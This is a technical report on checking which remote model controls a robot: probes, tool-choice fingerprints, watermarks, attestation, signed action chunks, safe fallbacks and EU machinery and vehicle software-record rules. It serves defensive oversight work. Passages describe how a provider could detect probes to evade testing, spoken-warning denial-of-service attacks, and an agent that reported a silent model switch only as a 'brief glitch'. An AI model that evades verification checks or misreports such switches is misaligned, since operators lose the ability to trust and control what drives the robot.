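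The operator can instead send probes, which are requests made only for the test, and keep the answers from reaching the motors. The robot still acts on ordinary answers during the test. With one probe for every ten ordinary requests, it would make 2,000 ordinary requests in that time and act on about 200 substituted answers. Sending all the probes before a shift avoids this, but the server could start substituting answers after the test ends.

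A silent update that affects every request is easier to catch, and a test could detect it on the first day.

### Favourite numbers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favour different choices. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked each model 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

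Bruckner collected answers to ten such questions, including requests for random colours, cities and coin flips, in four languages. The full survey used about 326,000 requests to 165 models on OpenRouter and cost $34.44. The distance between two models is the average difference between their answer distributions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common).

Bruckner measured how well this distance verifies a model by adjusting the limit until the test rejected genuine models as often as it accepted wrong ones. With all 40 combinations of question and language, both error rates were 7.3%. With only eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, they were 10.6%. An operator could run the smaller test cheaply every day, but would have to follow up a failure with a more reliable test.

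Answers also differed between providers offering the same model. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of these providers, and in ten pairs the answers differed more than answers from different models did in the most similar 5% of comparisons. The cause could be quantization, a hidden prompt or a different model, and the differences alone don't show which. An operator should therefore record the baseline through the same provider that the robot uses.

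The survey excluded models that always reason before they answer, because the reasoning changes which answers they give. An operator whose planner works this way would need to check that the planner's answers are still distinctive. Bruckner also did not measure how the answers drift over several months.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that uses stored reference answers, so the operator doesn't have to query the reference again for each audit. The test combines the *p*-values from five multiple-choice questions, asked 250 times in total, and costs at most about five cents for the four models the researchers priced. Across 240 combinations of requested and substituted model, detection rates were high when the substitute answered every request. In simulations, the researchers could also estimate what share of requests the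 substitute had answered. But changing the system prompt or other settings sometimes made the test reject a model that hadn't changed.

### Which tool the model picks

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's identity from its function calls alone, which makes it the closest of these tests to what a robot's planner does.

Each of their 20 probes gives the model a simple request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could all do it. The tools have descriptions of similar length and appear in random order, so a model's choices mostly reflect its own preferences. The researchers send each probe 50 times and record the share of times the model picks each tool. They then use the MMD to compare these shares with the reference's. Since two choices either match or don't, the calculation only requires adding up the squared differences between the shares. For the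 planner that switched from 80% "table" to 50%, this gives 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, as before.

The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never reported a difference when it compared a model with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine closed OpenAI models. A full audit takes 1,000 requests, but 500 were enough to distinguish 99.84% of the 630 pairs. The results held on a smaller set of 12 models when the tools had random strings for names, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on familiar office software.

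Wang and colleagues then gave five models different system prompts without changing their weights, so any rejection was a false alarm about the model's identity. Their test rejected 1 of 15 cases (7%), compared with 10 (67%) for the MMD text test and 8 (53%) for the rank test. For three of the five models, even a system prompt of a single space made the MMD text test reject the model.

This answers another of Cai and colleagues' objections, that differences between honest providers can cause false results. But a robot's operator needs to detect some of the changes that this test misses. If a gateway cuts the line "stop if a person comes within two metres" from the system prompt, the planner may still choose the same tools. The operator should add probes that show a person nearby and check whether the planner still calls the stop function.

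The test is also weak against partial substitution. It failed to detect GPT-4o-mini replacing GPT-4o once GPT-4o answered half of the requests, and GPT-5.4-mini replacing GPT-5.4 once GPT-5.4 answered 40%. A server that substituted only 10% of answers would probably pass.

To adapt the method to a planner, an operator could offer tools such as "go_to", "navigate" and "drive_to" with the same arguments, or ask the planner to fetch one of several identical cups. The test program has to record the calls without running them, because otherwise the robot would carry out all 50.

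### Replaying camera images to a policy server

A policy server returns numbers instead of words, but the same method should work with movements. The procedure below is extrapolated from the language-model tests and is not established.

During testing, the operator saves 50 observations exactly as the robot sent them, including the images, joint readings and instruction. They send each one to the server ten times and store the resulting action chunks as the baseline. Later, they replay the same observations and compare the new chunks with the stored ones. At 229 milliseconds per chunk, as in Nishio's example, the 500 requests use just under two minutes of server time. They upload about 390 megabytes in total.

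Because π0.5 and similar models start from random noise, the operator compares the spread of the movements, not single chunks. For two chunks *a* and *b*, the similarity score could be

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−*d*(*a*, *b*)² / 2*h*²),

where *d* is the distance between the two movements and *h* is a typical distance between baseline movements. The score is 1 for identical movements and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The rest of the MMD calculation and the permutation test stay the same.

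If the server lets the robot supply the starting noise, the operator can save the noise too and check that each new chunk matches the old one apart from rounding differences. This check would be far more sensitive than comparing spreads, and it doesn't require the weights, because the stored chunks replace a trusted copy of the model.

The choice of scenes matters because different VLAs can behave very similarly when they succeed at the same task, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*. If there is one cup on an empty table, almost any good model will reach straight for it. Better scenes have two reasonable answers, such as two cups at the same distance or an obstacle that the arm can pass on either side. The operator should also include scenes in which a wrong movement would be dangerous, even if they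 reveal less about the model's identity.

As with recomputed chunks, the operator should first measure how often an unchanged model fails the test and how often the test detects a known change. With a closed model, the operator may have no changed copy to test and can then measure only the false-alarm rate.

Replaying saved observations also skips the robot's own image preparation. If an update to the robot changes how it crops images, the replayed images will still be cropped correctly and the test will pass. The operator needs to check the image preparation code separately, for example by comparing its output for a stored raw image with the output recorded during testing.

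### How a provider could recognise the probes

A provider that knows which requests are probes can use the right model for those and a cheaper one for everything else. Cai and colleagues describe several ways to recognise known prompts, such as comparing hashes, matching text or looking for close similarity. Robot probes are even easier to recognise, because two photographs of the same scene from a real camera never match in every pixel. A server that receives the same image twice can be almost certain that it is a replay.

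The joint readings can also reveal a replay. After a real robot receives a chunk, its next readings show that the arm has moved as instructed. In a replay, the readings show the recorded movements instead. A provider could also notice probes that arrive at the same time every night, or from an office computer instead of a robot.

The operator can make all of this harder. If each probe is the first observation of a task, sent from a robot's own account in a new session, there is no earlier movement to compare it with. The operator can also record far more scenes than one test needs. A baseline of 5,000 scenes with ten replies each takes a little over three hours of server time and is enough for 100 tests of 50 scenes without reusing a scene. Repeating a scene within a test is still suspicious, so the operator can either spread the ten requests for each scene across different times and robots,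 or send each scene once and use more scenes. The operator has to record the whole baseline before the provider retires or changes the model.

AgentProv's results show why fresh probes help. A small Qwen model trained to copy a larger model's tool choices on 48 probes passed a test on those probes but failed on 12 new ones. To pass on unseen probes, a provider has to copy the larger model's behaviour in general, which removes much of the saving from using a smaller model.

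Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk by using real users' prompts, but they did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for the requests most likely to reveal the substitute. Honest providers have no reason to do this, so even a fixed set of probes should detect an accidental change or an unannounced update.

### Watermarks in a robot's movements

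A model's owner can make its outputs easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that only someone with a secret key can find. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, put the pattern in the random noise from which the model generates a movement. In up to five chunks per task, the server replaces the ordinary noise *z* with

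*z*′ = √(1 − *β*²) *z* + *βr*,

where *r* is noise generated from the secret key, the task's identifier and the chunk's number, and *β* sets the strength of the mark. Since *z*′ has the same distribution as ordinary noise, no single draw looks unusual to someone without the key.

To find the mark, the owner records the commands that reach the motors. They use their own copy of the model to search for the starting noise that would have produced those commands, then measure how closely it matches *r*. They repeat the comparison with 32 wrong keys to see how close a match can occur by chance. They add up the results over several tasks.

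Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 and LingBot-VA, a model that predicts how the scene will change before it chooses a movement. They used simulated robots with one arm (LIBERO-10) or two arms (RoboTwin). With 16 task attempts and a threshold set for 1% false alarms, they detected the mark every time in all four combinations of model and robot. For LingBot-VA on RoboTwin, the actual false-alarm rate on unmarked movements was 2.4%.

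| Model and robot | Task success without the mark | Task success with the mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, one arm | 96% | 96% |
| π0.5, two arms | 50% | 57% |
| LingBot-VA, one arm | 94% | 96% |
| LingBot-VA, two arms | 57% | 53% |

The changes go in both directions, so they don't suggest that the mark generally makes robots perform worse. Altering the movements afterwards, such as by smoothing or delaying them, usually failed to remove the mark. However, strong smoothing or added jitter did hide π0.5's mark on the one-armed robot, with almost no change in task success.

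The mark is meant to let an owner prove that somebody is reselling their service, so it should survive changes to the model. Detection still worked after the researchers fine-tuned LingBot-VA, removed 30% of its weights or converted it to 8 bits. An operator who wants to know whether the robot is still using the tested version needs a mark that disappears when the weights change.

Owners can issue several keys, so a provider could assign one to each version. But the server adds the mark when it draws the noise, separately from the weights, so a provider could run version 4 with version 3's key, just as it could write the wrong name in a version field. The operator would also need the provider's help to check the mark, because checking requires both the secret key and the model.

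A watermark is more useful against a reseller. If a reseller replaces the owner's VLA with a cheaper one, the mark disappears, and the owner can confirm this from the robot's recorded movements. Sun and colleagues put their mark in the weights instead. It is also designed to survive fine-tuning, but checking it requires replacing parts of the model with detection modules. A reseller would have to allow that access, whereas checking the mark in the noise requires only a log of the robot's movements.

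## Checking before the robot moves

A behavioural test needs hundreds of answers, and a robot may act on many of them before the test gives a result. A signature check takes under a millisecond, but it relies on the hardware that holds the signing key. An operator can combine both with attestation and recomputation by running each check at a point in the working day when its delay does little harm.

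### One shift of a warehouse arm

Suppose a VLA on a rented server controls a fixed arm that moves boxes from a shelf to a conveyor. The operator has a copy of the weights, and the server runs in a TEE that signs every action chunk. As in Nishio's example, a chunk holds 50 actions of 0.05 seconds each, the arm requests a new chunk every half-second, and the server takes 229 milliseconds to compute one.

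The other figures are assumptions. The gripper moves at up to 0.5 metres per second, a full attestation check takes two seconds, and a shift lasts eight hours. The network adds about 20 milliseconds, so a chunk arrives roughly a quarter of a second after the arm captures the image. The 20-millisecond figure assumes a nearby data centre, as *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives about 100 milliseconds as the average round trip to a cloud service.

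At the start of the day, while the arm is parked, it connects to the server and verifies the attestation report before sending any images. The report can show whether anyone could attach debugging tools to the virtual machine or the GPU, as Cohere's does. The operator then replays 500 saved observations as a behavioural test. Once the arm starts work, it checks the signature on every chunk. Overnight, a trusted machine recomputes a random 1% of the day's 57,600 chunks, which takes a little over two minutes of GPU time.

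| Check | Delay | What it catches | How far the arm may move first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation, on connecting | 2 seconds (assumed), with the arm parked | The wrong server, weights or settings, unless someone forges the report | Not at all |
| Probe set, before the shift | 2 minutes, with the arm parked | Large changes that affect most replies, even behind a forged report | Not at all if the change came overnight, a full shift if it came just after the test |
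| Signature, on every chunk | About 0.5 milliseconds | Altered, replayed or expired chunks, and any change of weights that the server records | Up to 0.25 seconds on the previous chunk, plus the stopping distance |
| Recomputation, overnight | None | Substituted chunks that fall in the sample | A full shift |

The signature figure comes from Guan's prototype and applies if the arm hashes its images while it waits for the reply. The gripper moves a quarter of a millimetre in half a millisecond.

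The slow checks are still necessary because a provider with a stolen attestation key would always pass both fast checks. If that provider substituted one chunk in 50, the overnight sample of 576 would almost certainly include a substituted chunk. If it substituted one in 1,000, the chance of sampling at least one would be 44% on the first night and 94% after five nights.

All of this also depends on the arm's own software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* counts the client's verification code among the parts that must be correct for attestation to be reliable.

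Delay costs most when a robot stands still until the next chunk arrives. *vla.cpp* tested this on a real UR10e arm, which carried out 25 actions at 20 per second and then waited. If *S* is the number of actions, *L* the round-trip time and Δ*t* the time between actions, the arm averages about

*S* / (*L* + *S*Δ*t*)

actions per second. As the round trip grew from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, the measured rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0. By this formula, a half-millisecond signature check would slow the fastest set-up by less than 0.1%.

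Pauses also make some tasks fail. In *VLALagBench*, robots had to release an object at a target moving at 0.1 metres per second, with a delay of 200 milliseconds per chunk. Robots running π0.5 succeeded 48.5% of the time when they stopped to wait for each chunk, and 81.5% when they kept moving while the server computed. The warehouse arm should therefore keep moving too, but then its buffer always holds some unexecuted actions.

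### Between the check and the movement

A check verifies the server only at the moment of the check, and the arm moves later. Before then, someone may load different weights, the connection may move to another machine, or a chunk of actions may become too old to use.

If the approved software lets an administrator load another checkpoint without a restart, the connection stays open. Repeating the attestation would miss the change because the new report would show the same start-up measurement as before. The signature check detects the change on the first chunk after it, provided the software takes the weight commitment from the files currently loaded. The operator can also use a measured configuration that forbids reloading.

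An intruder who takes over the running server is harder to catch, because they may be able to make it sign the old commitment. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research non-profit MITRE and two companies, proposes a way to limit this risk. Software inside the TEE checks the operating system and running programs at regular intervals and publishes a signed verdict. A failed verdict cancels all earlier approvals, even unexpired ones. If no verdict appears for twice the normal interval, the client should treat the machine as failed.

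If a check starts every *T* seconds and takes *c* seconds, an intruder who breaks in just after a good verdict can control the arm for at most *T* + *c* seconds before a bad verdict arrives, or 2*T* seconds if they suppress the verdicts. With a 60-second interval and a two-second check, these limits are 62 and 120 seconds, or 124 and 240 chunks. With a ten-second interval, they fall to 12 and 20 seconds.

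The first limit applies only if the check detects the change. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who stays within a program's expected behaviour, or who alters only its data, may go unnoticed. Overwriting the weights in the GPU's memory could well be such a change.

After a crash, a load balancer can connect the arm to a different machine, and the old machine's approval doesn't cover the new one. Spina and colleagues require a complete new attestation after any restart. They warn that a client that resumes an earlier TLS session continues to rely on old evidence. One of their remedies is to let resumption tickets last no longer than the attestation interval. They also rule out "early data", which a client sends before the handshake is complete, because an attacker could replay it to another server in the same pool.

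A new attestation takes two seconds in this example, and the arm runs out of usable actions well before then. The operator can avoid the pause by keeping a connection open to a spare server that the arm has already verified.

A late chunk is a problem even if the server is genuine. Normally, a chunk arrives 0.25 seconds after its image, so the arm skips the first five actions, whose time has passed, and carries out the next ten. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a client that uses latency estimates to choose the starting action. If a chunk arrives after the expiry time in the signed record, the arm refuses it.

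A chunk that arrived on time can still get too old in the arm's buffer. If the next one never comes, the arm has 35 actions left, enough for 1.75 seconds of movement. At full speed, the gripper would travel almost 90 centimetres based on an old view of the scene. Each action therefore also needs its own expiry time. If actions expire one second after the image is taken, the arm can continue for another 0.25 seconds, or about 12 centimetres, before it has to begin stopping.

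### When a check fails

An arm that refuses a chunk may be holding a heavy box above a conveyor, so it needs a safe way to stop. The type of check that failed determines how much of its buffer the arm can still use. If the signature on a new chunk is invalid, the previous chunk is still good, and the arm can follow it until it expires while requesting a replacement. Retrying is safe because the replacement also needs a valid signature. If a repeated attestation fails, everything the server has sent since the last successful one is suspect, and the arm should clear its buffer immediately.

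For a fixed arm, the simplest response is to hold its position with the motors on. Cutting the power could be much worse, since some suction grippers would then drop their load. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that an immediate stop can be unsafe when a robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. A two-legged robot that freezes mid-step may fall over, so after it stops accepting remote commands, its onboard balance controller has to bring it to a stable stance.

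Sometimes the robot should finish a movement, such as lowering the box to the nearest free surface. Software on the robot has to plan the movement using the robot's own sensors, since it can no longer rely on the server. The operator can test and approve a few such movements in advance.

Switching to an onboard model is usually less useful than it sounds. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* compares OpenVLA, which has about 7 billion parameters, with a 7.4-million-parameter action predictor that runs in real time on a robot. In Nishio's tests, the model small enough for a robot's computer succeeded about a third of the time on long tasks. Such a model might be good enough to put down a box and park the arm, but probably not to complete the robot's remaining work.

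The fallback works better if the remote computer already had a smaller role. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the robot proposes several movements and checks them against safety constraints itself, while a nearby server can predict their results and rank them. If the ranking is too old or the connection fails, the robot continues without it. It may choose worse movements, but they must still meet the same constraints. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) divides planning similarly. The cloud model chooses a destination, and the robot's own controller works out a safe path. The experiments covered only navigation on a flat surface.

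The robot also needs a rule for returning to the remote model. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a solar telescope with a chain of fallbacks that ends in manual observation. After three failed calls to its remote model, with a five-second timeout each, the system switches to a simpler mode within a minute. One successful call switches it back. A one-minute delay is acceptable for a telescope but not for a moving arm. One success is also weak evidence of a model's identity. If a server sent every second reply from a different model, it would pass half the time, and the arm would keep switching back and forth. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends resuming only after somebody has resolved the problem and renewed the robot's authority to act.

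A fallback can switch a robot to a different model without notice. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) describes an experiment in which a forced fallback moved an AI agent's requests from a local computer to the cloud. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and no audit record showed the change. The test used one small home-automation network, but a robot's software could easily have the same flaw. The software should log every switch and identify the model that took over.

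The last option is to call a person, who can find out which check failed and decide whether to restart. Nobody can do that in 0.25 seconds, so the arm has to reach a safe state on its own first. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging fallback routines by how often they succeed and how long they take after a deliberately introduced fault. To run such a test, the operator could corrupt signatures at many points in a task, including while the arm is holding a box at full height.

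### Strict and lenient rules

Under a strict policy, the robot acts on an output only if its check succeeds. The main argument for this is that a chunk with an invalid signature could contain any movement, and limits on speed and joint angles would catch only some of the dangerous ones. A robot that accepts unsigned chunks during an outage also gives attackers a reason to cause one. Refusing outputs can stop the robot, but people can easily notice when it has stopped.

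The argument for leniency is that checks also fail for innocent reasons. If this happens to one chunk in 100,000, a fleet of 50 arms that receives 2.88 million chunks per shift would have about 29 stops per shift under a rule that stops an arm at the first failure. Staff who have to restart arms all day may eventually switch the check off. Allowing one retry would remove nearly all of these stops if failures were independent, but network faults tend to affect several chunks in a row. In their survey of robot security, Liu and colleagues say that tests of a defence should report false stops and delays as well as the attacks it prevents.

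An attacker may also want the robot to stop. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studies attacks that play short safety warnings, such as "stop immediately", near a robot's microphone. The language model halts the robot, as it should if the warning is real. Filtering out such words would block the attack, but the robot would then ignore real warnings too.

Strict verification also lets an attacker stop a whole fleet without forging anything, by blocking access to an online attestation service. The attacker might do this when the arms are holding boxes over an aisle. Signature checks add little to this risk, because jamming the wireless network would stop remotely controlled arms anyway. Relying on an outside attestation service adds more. The operator can reduce that added risk by checking the evidence on site and treating a good result as valid for a few minutes,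 although this leaves more time between the check and the robot's use of an output.

A reasonable compromise is for the arm never to execute a chunk with an invalid signature, but to have some flexibility in how it stops. If an attestation renewal is late but the last result is still valid, the arm can finish moving the current box. If a behavioural test fails, the system should run a second test and alert a person.

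The operator can be more lenient if the robot limits what any model can make it do. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a delivery robot that carries a signed mission listing its permitted actions, objects and places. If the mission names Room 101 but a false sign leads the planner to choose Room 103, the robot refuses the trip, even though it would be physically safe. In 240 attack trials with two language models, the planners followed the attacker's change 109 times, and the software rejected all 109 resulting actions. It would also reject Room 103 if a substituted planner chose it. The experiments did not include a simulator or a real robot. The method suits planners much better than VLAs, because an action chunk has no destination field to compare with the mission.

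### Approving a new version

The arm needs a list of the versions it may accept. Each entry can contain the weight commitment, the configuration hash, the server's measurement and the robots allowed to use that version. The operator signs the list with a key that is on neither the robots nor the model's server. To introduce version 4 on a fleet of 50 arms that use version 3, the operator could proceed like this:

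1. They test version 4 on a separate server and record a new baseline for the behavioural test.
2. They sign a list that allows version 4 on three arms and version 3 on the other 47.
3. They watch the three arms at work, with a person nearby. Even 3,000 boxes without a serious error would be consistent with a true rate of about one in 1,000, so they keep watching after the trial.
4. They sign a list that allows version 4 on every arm, and keep the version 3 server ready for a while.
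5. They remove version 3 from the list.

If the trial goes badly, the operator signs a list without version 4, and the three arms return to version 3. This works only if version 3 is still available, and the provider of a hosted model may have shut it down.

*Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) explains why robots need stricter rollback rules than websites. When an update fails halfway, a website with half its servers updated can still serve customers while engineers decide what to do, but a robot with a half-installed grasping skill may move its arm the wrong way. The paper proposes that, after any failure, the system return to the version in its audit record and log the rollback. With a remote VLA, a half-finished update could combine version 4's weights with version 3's joint scaling. Each entry on the list should therefore be an approved combination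 of weights and settings, because this mixture would pass a check against separate lists.

Signatures alone don't prevent a return to a flawed version. Suppose the operator removed version 2 because it sometimes failed to notice a hand. An old list that allows version 2 still has a valid signature, so an attacker could put that list back on the robot. To prevent this, the operator numbers the lists, and the arm's security chip stores the highest number so far. The arm rejects any list with a lower number. To bring back an old version, the operator signs a new list that allows it and has a higher number.

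An attacker could instead stop the new list from reaching the arm. An expiry date on each list limits how long this works. If lists last seven days, the arm will accept a withdrawn version for at most a week after its last update. However, the arm will also stop if it misses a week of updates for an innocent reason.

Spina and colleagues set a similar minimum version for a server's firmware. They also combine two sets of approved software, one from the platform's vendor and one from the operator, and the operator's set can't override the vendor's. An intruder with the operator's account therefore can't approve a kernel the vendor has rejected. A robot maker could use the same arrangement to block model versions it knows to be dangerous.

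### What robot makers have adopted

Nobody appears to have published a robot system that combines attested serving, signed action chunks, behavioural probes and recomputation. The closest case is OpenMind, which develops an operating system for robots. NEAR AI (2025) announced that OpenMind was using NEAR AI's cloud service, which runs models in TEEs on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. The robot encrypts its data before sending it, and users receive a proof that they can check. NEAR AI later listed OpenMind among its production integrations and said that every inference generates an attestation.

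The 2025 announcement presents this as privacy protection for people with robots in their homes. It doesn't mention comparing the model with a tested version or keeping the robot still when a check fails. It discloses that NEAR AI's founder is a personal investor in OpenMind.

OpenMind's *Multi-Provider Large Language Model API* describes a simpler path, in which the robot sends its requests to OpenMind's gateway with an API key, and NEAR AI is one of several providers behind that gateway. The listed reply fields include the model's name but no signature or attestation. In OpenMind's example code, the software checks the format of the reply and passes it on to actions such as speaking and moving. OpenMind may verify the attestation elsewhere, for example at the gateway, but the robot would then have to trust the gateway. The robot probably has time to check the attestation, since the documentation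 for OpenMind's multi-agent service gives response times of 300 milliseconds in emergencies and up to two seconds otherwise.

OpenGradient's *The Problem with Robots Today* proposes verified inference for surgical and factory robots, but names no robot that uses the method and describes the company's network as a testnet. LiveKit's overview of remote inference divides the loop into sensor input, cloud policy and action execution. It includes no step for checking which policy sent the actions, leaving that check to customers.

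Research has made little progress on verifying which remote model is answering a robot. Liu and colleagues list cloud-model authentication and endpoint attestation among the subjects for future work. Gong and colleagues, who reviewed 96 papers, warn that a compromised cloud service could influence a robot's decisions. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* sorts attacks into jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection, and none of these categories covers a provider that answers with a different model.

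An operator who runs an open VLA on rented machines could build most of the chain now with existing tools for attestation and weight commitments. They would still have to write the code that signs each chunk on the server and the code that stops the robot safely when a check fails.

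## Version records that safety rules require

The law may require a record of the software that controls a robot. In the European Union, the main rules are in the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, a machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to that software. The wording fits programs stored on the robot much better than it fits a remote model.

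### What a machine has to record

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023) covers most powered machines with moving parts, including industrial robot arms. It excludes road vehicles, military machines, research machines built for temporary use in laboratories, and many household appliances.

The most relevant part is section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, on "protection against corruption", which here means accidental or deliberate damage to software, data or signals. It contains five duties:

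1. Connecting another device to the machine, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
2. Hardware that carries signals or data to critical software needs adequate protection, and the machine must collect evidence when anyone interferes with it.
3. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements.
4. The machine must be able to show, at any time, which installed software it needs to operate safely.
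5. The machine must collect evidence of interventions in the software and of changes to installed software or its configuration.

The safety rules require collecting evidence of legitimate changes as well as attacks, so a technician's update should leave a record just as an intruder's would.

Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after the machine is first sold or used. The log must keep entries for five years. If a manufacturer uploads new person-detection software on 1 March 2027, the log must still show it in February 2032. The log's only legal purpose is to prove conformity when a national authority asks for it, so an operator in a dispute with a model provider may need a separate record.

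Manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy must also make these machines record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year.

Under Section 1.2.6, losing the network connection must not create a hazard or cause the machine to drop what it is holding. A warehouse arm that loses the connection to its policy server must therefore keep hold of any box it is carrying.

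None of these provisions mentions hashes, signatures or attestation. A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to supply technical detail. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the standards bodies aimed to publish it in October 2026.

### The start date and the 2026 amendment

The Regulation was first published with a start date of 14 January 2027 because several dates had been miscalculated. A correction five days later moved the start to 20 January, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Industry representatives later asked for the rules on corruption and logging to start on 11 December 2027, according to IBF Solutions. In April 2026, the European Commission told its expert group that it expected no delay.

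An amendment published on 24 July 2026 kept the January date, but under it most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's articles on automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 (EUR-Lex has the text). Those articles concern the AI system rather than software installed on a product, so the new requirements may cover remote models more clearly. Until the Commission writes them, manufacturers have to work with the existing wording.

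### Software "installed" on the machine

When a warehouse robot gets its waypoints from a planner on a provider's server, it isn't clear whether the planner belongs on the software list that the robot must be able to show.

The argument for leaving the planner out is that the fourth duty covers software "installed on" the machinery, while the planner's weights are installed in a data centre. The first duty mentions "any remote device that communicates with the machinery", so the drafters had remote equipment in mind and still limited the list to installed software. The five-year log likewise covers only versions that someone has "uploaded", and a provider that changes its own server uploads nothing to the robot. The definition of source code also refers to the "currently installed version" of a product's software.

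The third duty is the main argument for including the planner, because it covers software and data that are critical for compliance, wherever they are. The planner is critical in this sense if the manufacturer relies on it to stop the robot when a person comes near. The fifth duty is ambiguous. It requires evidence of "intervention in the software or a modification of the software installed on" the machine, and "installed" could apply to the software in both cases or only to the software being modified. The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, support a broad reading because they state that the Regulation should cover safety risks from new digital technologies (EUR-Lex).

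The first duty applies to a remote planner under almost any interpretation. IBF Solutions takes "remote devices" to mean devices connected through the internet, which include the provider's server. The manufacturer must therefore ensure that the connection doesn't lead to a hazardous situation, whichever model sends the outputs. But this duty concerns the result, so the manufacturer could meet it without recording any model version.

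It seems more natural to read the requirements for the list and the log narrowly and the duty to protect critical software broadly. On these readings, the manufacturer's duties for the planner depend on the robot's design. If a laser scanner and a controller on the robot stop it for people regardless of the planner's output, the manufacturer can argue that the planner isn't necessary for safe operation. If the robot relies on the planner to detect people, the manufacturer must identify and protect software that another company can replace overnight, which would be hard without attestation or a similar check.

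A manufacturer can also include the remote model in the robot's own records by storing a list of approved model versions on the robot. Because the list is installed on the machine, changing it should leave evidence even under the narrow reading.

The Commission's expert group endorsed a chapter of official guidance on these provisions, covering corruption and control systems, on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The complete guide was still to come, and it won't be binding. During a discussion of seat belts in the April meeting, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text.

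### How vehicle rules number approved software

UN Regulation 156 ties software to safety approval much more directly. It applies to cars, lorries, trailers and tractors that permit software updates, according to Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*. The software company itemis says the regulation has covered all newly produced vehicles in the EU since July 2024.

An authority approves a vehicle's systems under separate UN regulations. For each regulation, the manufacturer can assign an RXSWIN, a software identification number in which X stands for the regulation's number. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so its software is identified by the R79SWIN. The manufacturer must protect the number and make it readable from the vehicle (Intecs Solutions, 2021).

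The manufacturer keeps a register that lists the software versions belonging to each number, with checksums or hashes for detecting changes. An inspector can read the number from a car and look up which software the car should contain.

The manufacturer must assess every update and document whether it affects an approved system. If the update leads to an extended or new approval, the system's software identification number must change. A small correction to the steering software that leaves the approval intact creates a new version with a new hash, but the steering system's number, the R79SWIN, can stay the same. Identifying the exact files therefore requires the register, because the number identifies only the approved state.

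Regulators are still deciding where the number is necessary. According to one working paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, updating a registered vehicle requires a number for every approval assessed during the update, except for systems the manufacturer doesn't plan to update. In February 2026, the carmakers' association OICA doubted the value of adding the number to each UN regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2026).

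The scheme assumes that the manufacturer controls the updates and sends them to the vehicle. To fit a remote model into it, the provider would have to supply a fixed version for the register, with hashes of the weights and settings, and announce every change early enough for the manufacturer to assess it. The provider would also have to give the vehicle a way to confirm that the server runs the registered version, because an inspector can examine a control unit in a car but not a GPU in a data centre.

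Robot makers could voluntarily assign one approval number to each tested combination of weights, settings and onboard software, and have the robot display it. They would issue a new number whenever a change required a new safety assessment.

### Remote processing and industrial robots

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements, which include most connected robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

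This law explicitly treats a product's "remote data processing" as part of the product. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), processing meets the Act's definition if it happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its development.

A VLA that a robot maker trained and runs on rented GPUs probably meets all three conditions. If so, the maker has to secure the policy server as part of the robot. A general-purpose planner from another company meets the first two conditions, but usually not the third. Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Remote Data Processing Solutions* (2026), a summary based on the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, states that general-purpose services from third parties normally fall outside the definition. The Commission published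 its final, non-binding guidance in July.

The Act therefore covers remote models best when the robot maker controls them. If a third party provides the planner, the maker must still assess the robot's own security risks, including the risk that an attacker redirects its requests. But if the provider deliberately replaces its own model, that is not an attack, and the change may not count as a vulnerability or incident that anyone has to report.

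Manufacturers of industrial robots also use ISO 10218, a two-part international safety standard. According to ANSI, the US standards organisation, the 2025 edition of Part 1 added requirements for cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". That limit covers tampering that could make a robot arm strike someone, but may not cover theft of the robot's production data.

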